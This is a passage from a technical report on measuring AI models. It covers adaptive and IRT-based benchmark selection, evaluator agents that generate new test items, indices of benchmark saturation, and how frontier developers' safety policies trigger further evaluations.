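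Similar reductions are possible for safety tests. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks. Where the method could reach a rank correlation of 0.9 with the full results, it used at least 80% fewer items.

### Writing new tests for a suspected weakness

All these methods choose from existing items. If an alarm concerns something that those items barely test, the evaluator needs new ones. Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation*, use a second language model, the evaluator agent, to write them:

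1. The target model answers an existing benchmark, and the experimenters save its answers and reasoning.
2. The evaluator agent reads a selection of right and wrong answers, proposes a hypothesis about the target's weaknesses, and writes a question to test it.
3. A judge model checks that the question is correct, relevant and difficult. This step rejects 40–70% of questions, depending on the subject.
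4. A similarity check rejects another 20–50% for being too close to existing questions.
5. The target answers the question, and the evaluator agent uses the result to refine its hypothesis.

On legal questions, the evaluator agent found that GPT-4o-mini struggled with long clauses containing several exceptions, and with clauses that looked alike but differed in wording. On TruthfulQA, it found that the model struggled with little-known facts that resemble common myths. Twenty people checked 20 of the generated TruthfulQA questions. The majority agreed with the judge model on every question, although reviewers agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

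For forecasting, Brown and colleagues tested whether a model's probabilities were consistent. If a model gives event A a 50% chance, and event B a 40% chance if A happens, it should give a 20% chance to both happening. Inconsistency scores were about twice as high on the new questions as on the original ones. They also depended on which model wrote the questions. GPT-4o's inconsistency score was 0.33 on questions from Llama 3.1 70B and 0.62 on those from DeepSeek-R1.

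These scores therefore depend on the search as well as the model. Suppose an evaluator agent writes 200 questions that a model answers correctly 90% of the time, and keeps only the 20 or so that the model gets wrong. The model's score on the new test is 0%, but if its errors were random, it would answer about 90% of the same questions correctly on a second attempt. Task elicitation is useful for identifying the kinds of weakness a model has, but measuring how common they are requires a separate sample of questions. Questions written for strong models were generally hard for weaker ones too, so some of the weaknesses were not specific to one model.

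Brown and colleagues mostly looked for failures. After an alarm about a new ability, an evaluator could instead look for tasks that the model solves even though its other results suggest it would fail. Their experiments used models from early 2025 or earlier and generated at most 160 questions per test, so they don't show how well the method works on today's frontier models.

New tasks can also fill gaps in a benchmark's range of difficulty. *SecProbe* (2026) generates cybersecurity tasks for coding agents at the ability levels where existing tasks provide the least information. It needed 244 accepted tasks to shrink the largest gap to 30% of its original size, compared with 328 when it generated tasks at random.

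### What efficient selection can miss

Efficient selection relies on the assumption that items that were hard for earlier models will also be hard for the next one, but a new ability can make this false.

If a model has an ability of 0 and an item has a slope of 1.5 and a difficulty of 4, IRT predicts a 0.25% chance that the model will solve the item. The item therefore seems to provide about a hundredth of the information of one with the same slope that the model solves half the time, and an adaptive test would almost never select it. If the model has acquired a skill that lets it solve this item 60% of the time, the test will not reveal the skill.

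Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 1,000 items need a skill that no earlier model had. A new model solves each of the 20 half the time and is otherwise no better than its predecessor. Running the whole benchmark once would produce about ten surprising successes. An adaptive test of 40 items would probably include none of the 20. With 40 items chosen at random, the chance of at least one surprising success is 33%. With 100, it is 64%.

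If a model improves at everything, an adaptive test reaches the hardest items because correct answers raise the model's estimated ability. But Hofmann and colleagues warn that items no earlier model solved all receive the same maximum difficulty. The test can then show that the new model is stronger than the old ones, but it can't accurately measure how much stronger until newer results show which of those items are harder.

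Evaluators often remove such items before the test begins. Spagliardi and colleagues drop items whose results barely vary between models, which, with at most 82 models, means items on which every model behaved the same way. Li and colleagues drop low-variance items too, along with items that more than 95% of models solve and items whose results correlate below 0.1 with models' total scores. A low correlation can mean that an item is faulty or that it tests a skill unrelated to general ability. Once evaluators stop running an item, they can't find out whether it has become useful.

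Some item scores are meant to identify room for future progress. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) describes one that measures how steeply the chance of success on an item rises with ability, measured at the ability of the best model so far. The score is low both for items that model has mastered and for items that seem impossible for it, because in both cases the chance of success barely changes near that ability.

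The cost adjustment adds a bias against long tasks. An item that costs 60 times as much has to provide 60 times as much information to be worth running. The evaluation could therefore miss an ability that appears only in long, expensive tasks, where progress may matter most.

Li and colleagues tested how well old difficulty estimates work for newer models. They estimated item properties on the ARC science questions from 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. The error in estimated ability rose from 0.084 to 0.126, and the error in estimated accuracy rose from 3.2 to 4.4 points. When they left out the Mixtral family, whose architecture differs from most of the others, the ability error was only 0.091. The method still worked for later models, but an average error over hundreds of them is weak evidence of how well it works for the rare model with a new ability.

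Predicting scores instead of measuring them has a similar effect. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* predicts a new model's scores from a few known ones, using only data from models released earlier. Across 27 models, the median error fell from 9.2 points with one known score to 2.6 with ten, partly because known scores count as having no error. More importantly for monitoring, a predicted score has no residual, so an evaluator who skips a benchmark because its score seems predictable won't find out if the prediction is wrong.

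Predicted scores also distort correlations. Suppose two benchmarks correlated at 0.8 among earlier models but correlate at 0.5 among new ones. If the evaluator tests only half of the new models on the second benchmark and predicts the other half's scores from the old relationship, the correlation will appear to be 0.72, which hides most of the drop.

Adaptive selection changes success rates as well. If it works as intended, every model gets items that it solves about half the time, so a weak model and a strong one can both score 50%. The problem also occurs outside IRT. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that in a conversation, a model's first answer affects what the user asks next. Comparing two models on these later questions can therefore rank them differently from a test that gives both the same questions.

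### Keeping the comparison fair

The most direct way to avoid mistaking a change in the test for a change in the model is to give every model the same set of anchor items, whatever else the adaptive rule selects. Suppose one model scores 60% on a benchmark, and its successor scores 55% after the evaluator has added harder items. The successor may be worse, or the harder items may have lowered its score. If the older model solved 60% of the anchors and the successor solves 70%, the harder items are the more likely explanation.

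The evaluator can also use anchors to put old and new items on one scale. If the anchors had an average difficulty of 0 in the old IRT fit and −0.8 in the new one, adding 0.8 to every new difficulty and ability aligns the two. If the scales also have different units, the evaluator first rescales the new one so that the anchors' difficulties have the same spread as before. Without this link, the evaluator can't compare a score on the new test with the old trend.

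Leaked anchors would distort the link because newer models would do well on them, making the other new items look harder than they are and the models look more capable. An evaluator should therefore keep the anchors private and check whether any has become easier relative to the rest. Such an anchor may have leaked or may depend on the new ability, so removing it automatically could hide the change under investigation.

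A random share of items protects against the blind spot in adaptive selection. The evaluator draws it from the full pool, including items that seemed impossible or uninformative, and gives every model the same items. The evaluator should monitor success distributions and correlations only on the anchors and the random share, because the models' earlier answers did not influence which of these items they received. As a related precaution, Spagliardi and colleagues build one of their fixed subsets by taking items in turn from four ranges of difficulty. This keeps the subset from concentrating on items of medium difficulty, but it doesn't restore items that the variance filter removed.

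These precautions reduce the saving from adaptive testing. A random sample of 100 items is more than twice as large as the whole ATLAS test on HellaSwag, and the accuracy estimated from that sample can still have a standard error of 5 percentage points.

Evaluators need to set stopping rules before the follow-up begins. Repeating a task only until the first success leads to an overestimate of the success rate, as happened with PassUntil at r = 1. Similarly, an evaluator who keeps testing new domains until one shows a gain will eventually find a gain by chance. A sound rule might allow exactly 100 further attempts at each task, regardless of the results. Stopping at a given standard error, as ATLAS does, is also much safer than stopping at a welcome result. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) recommends writing down what a test will change, what it will keep the same and what response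 the evaluator expects before looking at the results. This makes it harder to reinterpret an unexpected result as a success.

An evaluator can't confirm an alarm with the same results that triggered it. Suppose a model solves each of 100 tasks 10% of the time and has not changed. If the evaluator runs each task ten times, about one task will have four or more successes by chance, an observed success rate of at least 40%. If the evaluator picks out that task and runs it ten more times, the new attempts will on average give 10%, while pooling the old and new attempts would give about 25%. Fresh attempts remove this bias for the chosen task, but the evaluator needs fresh tasks to support a claim about a whole subject.

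The models that help build a test also need separate treatment. If two equally capable models each solve half the tasks in a pool, independently of each other, a test built from the tasks one model fails will give that model 0% and the other about 50%. *SecProbe* avoids this by using six models to generate and calibrate tasks, then freezing the pool of 353 tasks before testing three other models, so those three models' results can't influence which tasks they face.

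Even the hardest anchors are sometimes too easy for a new model. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) handles this by generating new items near the limit of the model's ability and placing them on the scale defined by the anchors. To do this accurately, an evaluator needs results from several models, including some that also took the old test. Saved copies of older open models can link the new items to the old test if they solve those items at least occasionally, but very few models give useful results on harder items.

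With so few models, the usual right-or-wrong version of IRT gives unstable estimates. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) gets more information from multiple-choice questions by modelling which wrong answer each model prefers, and obtains useful item estimates from only five models. Most coding and agent tasks have no fixed list of wrong answers, so the evaluator can record partial progress instead. The difficulty of the newest tasks will still remain uncertain until more models can solve them.

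## What evaluation suites and developers monitor now

To respond to a meta-signal, evaluators need to store the result for each item, report how results vary, calculate how benchmarks correlate, and state beforehand what they will do if one of these statistics changes. Several major suites store item results and report variation, at least in part. Correlations appear mainly in one-off studies, and the rules that developers have published mostly concern new models and test scores.

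### What the main suites record

HELM, which Stanford researchers released in 2022, reports seven metrics: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. If a model answers more questions correctly but becomes overconfident, HELM can show both changes, but an accuracy leaderboard would miss the overconfidence.

BIG-bench, released the same year, went further and measured the shape of progress. Its creators tested models of different sizes and calculated two statistics from the steps in score between one model and the next largest:

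linearity = total gain / √(mean squared step)

breakthroughness = total gain / √(median squared step)

If five models score 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40%, linearity and breakthroughness are both 4. If they score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 40%, linearity falls to 2.2, but breakthroughness rises to 40 because the one large step does not affect the median step. Breakthroughness can identify a jump only after a model has made it, and it is very sensitive to small changes among the weaker models. With scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 40%, it is 400, although the jump is almost the same size.

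HELM and BIG-bench now matter mostly for what later researchers built from them. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) cites a version of HELM for financial tasks, and Kearns used the harder BIG-bench subtasks to look for a general factor.

Inspect, the open-source evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), makes the first two steps easy. It logs every attempt and can repeat each item and combine the repeats into a mean or pass@k. Whether outsiders see any of this depends on who runs the test. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, first published in December 2025, presents aggregate trends.

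Epoch AI's benchmarking hub lists scores by model and benchmark, includes logs for many of Epoch's own runs, and supplies data for the ECI. Artificial Analysis runs its benchmarks itself and publishes the individual scores along with a composite, the Intelligence Index. Researchers have used both collections to calculate correlations, as Burnham did when he found "Claudiness", but those were separate analyses, not regular checks that trigger alerts.

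METR runs tasks repeatedly and publishes each model's time horizon with an interval. It also checks for cheating and compares results with the long-term trend, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. These checks are close to the follow-up needed after an alarm, but they depend on expert judgment at each step.

### Monitoring the tests

Some newer tools watch for benchmarks that have stopped being useful. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, collected scores from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. They began with 416 benchmarks and kept the 158 that met their data requirements, including scores for at least three models. Their index has three components:

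- **Separation** combines two statistics. One is the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the observed range. The other is the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the scores.
- **Headroom** is mostly 1 minus the average score, with more weight on stronger models. A fifth of it comes from a projection of the average 30 days ahead.
- **Use** measures how many models report the benchmark, again with more weight on stronger ones.

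To judge how strong a model is, Zhu and colleagues count its wins against other models on all the benchmarks except the one they are assessing. This stops a benchmark from influencing its own headroom and use scores through the weights. They then combine the components:

health = 0.326 × separation + 0.357 × headroom + 0.316 × use

| Benchmark | Separation | Headroom | Use | Health | Rank of 158 |
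|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 1 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 16 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 57 |
| HumanEval | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 113 |
| GSM8K | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 140 |

Seven benchmarks that researchers widely regard as saturated have an average health index of 0.225, compared with 0.605 for five that frontier developers still use. Zhu and colleagues treat this only as a check that the index is plausible. The comparison is partly circular, because developers' use of a benchmark is both a component of the index and a reason to call the benchmark active.

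The single health score can also hide a weakness in one of its components. AIME 2025 ranks 16th despite little headroom, because it is widely used and still separates the models in the sample. Leaving headroom out of the formula changes a benchmark's rank by 16 places on average, and by 82 in one case. An evaluator deciding whether to replace a test should look at the three components separately.

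Headroom also depends on the average model's score, while an early warning usually concerns the best model. If the best model scores 100% and many others score 40%, the test appears to have plenty of headroom even though it can't measure progress beyond the best model. For metrics without a fixed maximum, Zhu and colleagues set the best observed score to 80 out of 100, so those tests always have some headroom.

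Hudson's method acts on a similar measurement automatically. It draws on public scores for 288 models and 452 benchmarks, and gives each benchmark a weight:

weight = discrimination × coverage × recency

Discrimination is the spread of the ten best scores among models released in the past 12 months. Coverage is the share of those models with a score on the benchmark, and recency measures how new the models with scores are. Each factor runs from 0 to 1. A benchmark with a discrimination of 0.9, coverage of 0.2 and recency of 0.3 separates the leading models well but gets a weight of only 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054.

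The weights feed into an Elo rating, a system from chess in which a player gains points for each win. Here a model wins against another by scoring higher on a benchmark both have taken, and the benchmark's weight determines how many points the win is worth. Hudson recalculates the weights for each month. His chart of coding benchmarks shows HumanEval and MBPP losing most of their ability to distinguish the best models over time, while agentic tests such as SWE-bench Verified still distinguish them through 2026.

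### When a shrinking spread justifies a new test

Suppose ten leading models have evenly spaced scores on a benchmark, and rerunning any of them changes its score by a standard deviation of 1 point. A year later, ten new models score much higher:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Range of scores | 52 to 79% | 92 to 96.5% |
| Standard deviation between models | 8.6 points | 1.4 points |
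| Gap between 10th and 90th percentiles | 21.6 points | 3.6 points |
| Pairs that differ by more than 2% of the range | 100% | 100% |
| Share of the variance due to reruns | 1% | 48% |

By the second year, about half of the differences between models could be noise, so the benchmark is a poor guide to which model is better. The standard deviation and the percentile gap show the decline, but the share of differing pairs does not, because its threshold shrinks along with the range. This affects results in the Benchmark Health Index, where HumanEval gets a perfect 1.0 for the share of differing pairs, based on only four models.

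An evaluator could turn the last row into a rule, such as "introduce a harder test when noise exceeds 25% of the variance in two consecutive quarters". The evaluator should then run several models on both the old and new tests to link the two scales.

The rule also needs a check on headroom. A small spread in scores around 95% suggests that the test is too easy, while a small spread around 1% suggests that it is too hard. Around 50%, the models may be equally good. Hudson's formula gives a low weight in all three cases, so a test that no model could solve would still receive almost no weight when one model achieved its first few successes.

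Hudson expects the method to suppress contaminated benchmarks as well, but this works only if the leak helps the leading models about equally. Suppose ten models score 50%, 51% and so on up to 59%, and a leak raises the best score to 89%. The standard deviation rises from 2.9 to 10.8 points, so the leaked benchmark gains influence.

Changing the weights can also change a model's rating when no answers have changed, much as refitting the AECI does. Evaluators who want to use such ratings as an alarm should therefore keep a version with fixed weights.

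### What triggers an evaluation in safety policies

Leading developers have written policies for managing severe risks from their models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of evaluations among the features these policies share, such as testing during training, before deployment and after deployment. The triggers for these evaluations differ considerably between companies.

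Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) use these:

| Trigger | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | A risk report every three to six months | "Periodic deeper dives", with no interval given |
| New model | A separate analysis if it is "significantly more capable" | Automated tests before every covered deployment |
| Test score | Left to judgment | "Indicative thresholds" set in advance |
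| Unexpected progress | A doubled pace can count towards a risk threshold | An unexpectedly large gain can bring a minor update under the framework |

Anthropic publishes its risk reports on a schedule, so one report could cover several releases. Between early April and late July 2026, the company announced five models, from Mythos Preview to Opus 5. If Anthropic determines that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days start with that determination, so the deadline does not speed up the discovery of a change.

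The policy doesn't define "significantly more capable" with a number. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. This flexibility lets the company consider unanticipated evidence, but it prevents outsiders from knowing in advance which result would require action.

The part of Anthropic's policy closest to a meta-signal is its threshold for AI that automates AI research. One way to meet the threshold is for the company to observe or expect "double the rate of progress" in overall capability, compared with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the increase.

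Anthropic defines doubling the pace of progress on a multiplicative scale. If computing power and better algorithms together bring a ninefold gain in a normal year, a year at twice the pace brings an 81-fold gain. The company tries to measure this from benchmark scores using the slope ratio. Meeting the threshold calls for stronger safeguards, and for external review if the risk report leaves out important information, but it doesn't trigger a specific series of further tests.

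OpenAI's framework is closer to the staged approach, in which a test that takes few resources is followed by one that takes more. OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on every covered model, each with a preset score indicating that the model may have reached a dangerous capability. An internal committee reviews the results and either decides whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or asks for a "deep dive", which may involve expert testing or laboratory studies.

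OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that some automated tests can rule out a dangerous capability but can't establish one. A model that fails such a test probably lacks the capability, while one that passes needs further study.

OpenAI's pace threshold is much higher than Anthropic's. OpenAI rates AI self-improvement "Critical", its highest risk level, if a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. After three months at that pace, models would already have gained as much as in 15 months at the 2024 pace. The leading indicator is an AI agent that does research better than any human, and detecting one requires a direct test of ability.

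OpenAI recently used the staged approach with its upcoming model Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. After this warning, OpenAI gathered more evidence and ran further evaluations. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the threshold.

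According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now also needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework.

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models again after every sixfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy had a similar rule, with a fourfold increase or six months of fine-tuning.

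In 2025, Google DeepMind's framework described alert thresholds, which should warn that a model might reach a dangerous capability before the next round of tests. To set one, evaluators have to assume a pace of progress. Suppose scores rise by 5 points a month, tests run every three months, and the danger level is 70%. The alert threshold must then be 55% or lower. If the pace doubles, a model that scored just under 55% will reach 70% in about six weeks, halfway to the next test. An evaluator who tracks the pace could shorten the interval or lower the threshold, even if no model has set off an alert.

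### The missing link between signals and tests

Together, these systems contain most of the parts of adaptive evaluation. Inspect can store repeated attempts, and researchers have calculated correlations and residuals from public scores. Hudson's system automatically changes the weights of existing tests when the spread shrinks, but it doesn't choose new tests. OpenAI has score thresholds that can lead to deeper tests, and the triggers in the two companies' policies rely on model releases, scores, the calendar and judgment. The full proposal would connect these parts. For example, a rule could require 100 more attempts at each related task after a certain rise in first successes, or tests in a new domain after a certain drop in a correlation.

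Outsiders rarely have item-level results or complete run settings, which makes benchmarks harder to monitor. Inconsistent harnesses can also affect the monitoring methods. For example, on tests where models can use tools, Zhu and colleagues measure separation without the tools but include the gains from tools when measuring headroom, so the two components can describe different conditions.

Publishing more item-level data would help, but it could also shorten the benchmark's useful life. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, point out that public items are easier to leak or train on, while public procedures let outsiders judge whether a test is sound. They recommend keeping a protected pool of items that experts continually renew, under independent oversight.

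A compromise would be to publish each model's successes and failures under anonymous item numbers. Outsiders could then calculate success distributions, flips and correlations without seeing the items. They still couldn't check whether an item was faulty or whether a surprising success came from cheating, so an independent reviewer would need access to the items and transcripts.

Replacing hard items is also expensive, because as models improve, more of the useful questions are ones that only a few experts can write. Esposito and Zhang argue that the cost rises at an increasing rate with difficulty, although they assume this in their mathematical model. They also argue that companies will invest too little in good tests, because much of the benefit goes to others. They cite SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks on which models surpassed humans within 18 months, as an example of how quickly a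 test can become too easy.

Running the tests repeatedly adds to the cost. Suppose a battery has 20 benchmarks of 500 items each and an attempt costs 50 cents on average. One run of the battery costs $5,000 per model, and ten attempts at every item cost $50,000. Confirming a fall in a correlation from 0.90 to 0.73 requires 57 independent models per period. Testing them would cost $285,000 per period with single attempts and nearly $3 million with ten, and that many independent frontier models may not exist.

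Correlations have another weakness that more money wouldn't fix. The ADeLe Team, which develops a method for rating the demands of tasks, notes that factor analysis misses an ability if most models have it or most lack it, because the ability then explains little of the variation between models. Suppose a skill adds 10 points to a model's score on a benchmark. It contributes 25 squared points to the variance when half the models have it, but fewer than 5 when only one model in twenty does. The signal is therefore weak when few models have the skill, which is when an early warning would be most useful.

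The team makes a related objection to the ECI, which is that its scale depends on the models and benchmarks used to fit it. The team's own method, ADeLe, defines 18 abilities in advance and rates how much of each ability a task requires. Evaluators can then compare models on scales that don't change when new models are added. In tests on 15 models, ADeLe predicted which items from unfamiliar tasks a model would solve, scoring between 0.73 and 0.85 on an accuracy measure where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

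A fixed scale would make it easier to see when a new model succeeds at a difficulty level where earlier models failed. But an evaluator who fixes the list of abilities in advance could miss one that isn't on it. The 15 models also date from early 2025 or before, and the ADeLe Team says the method needs new versions to keep up with more powerful models and agents.
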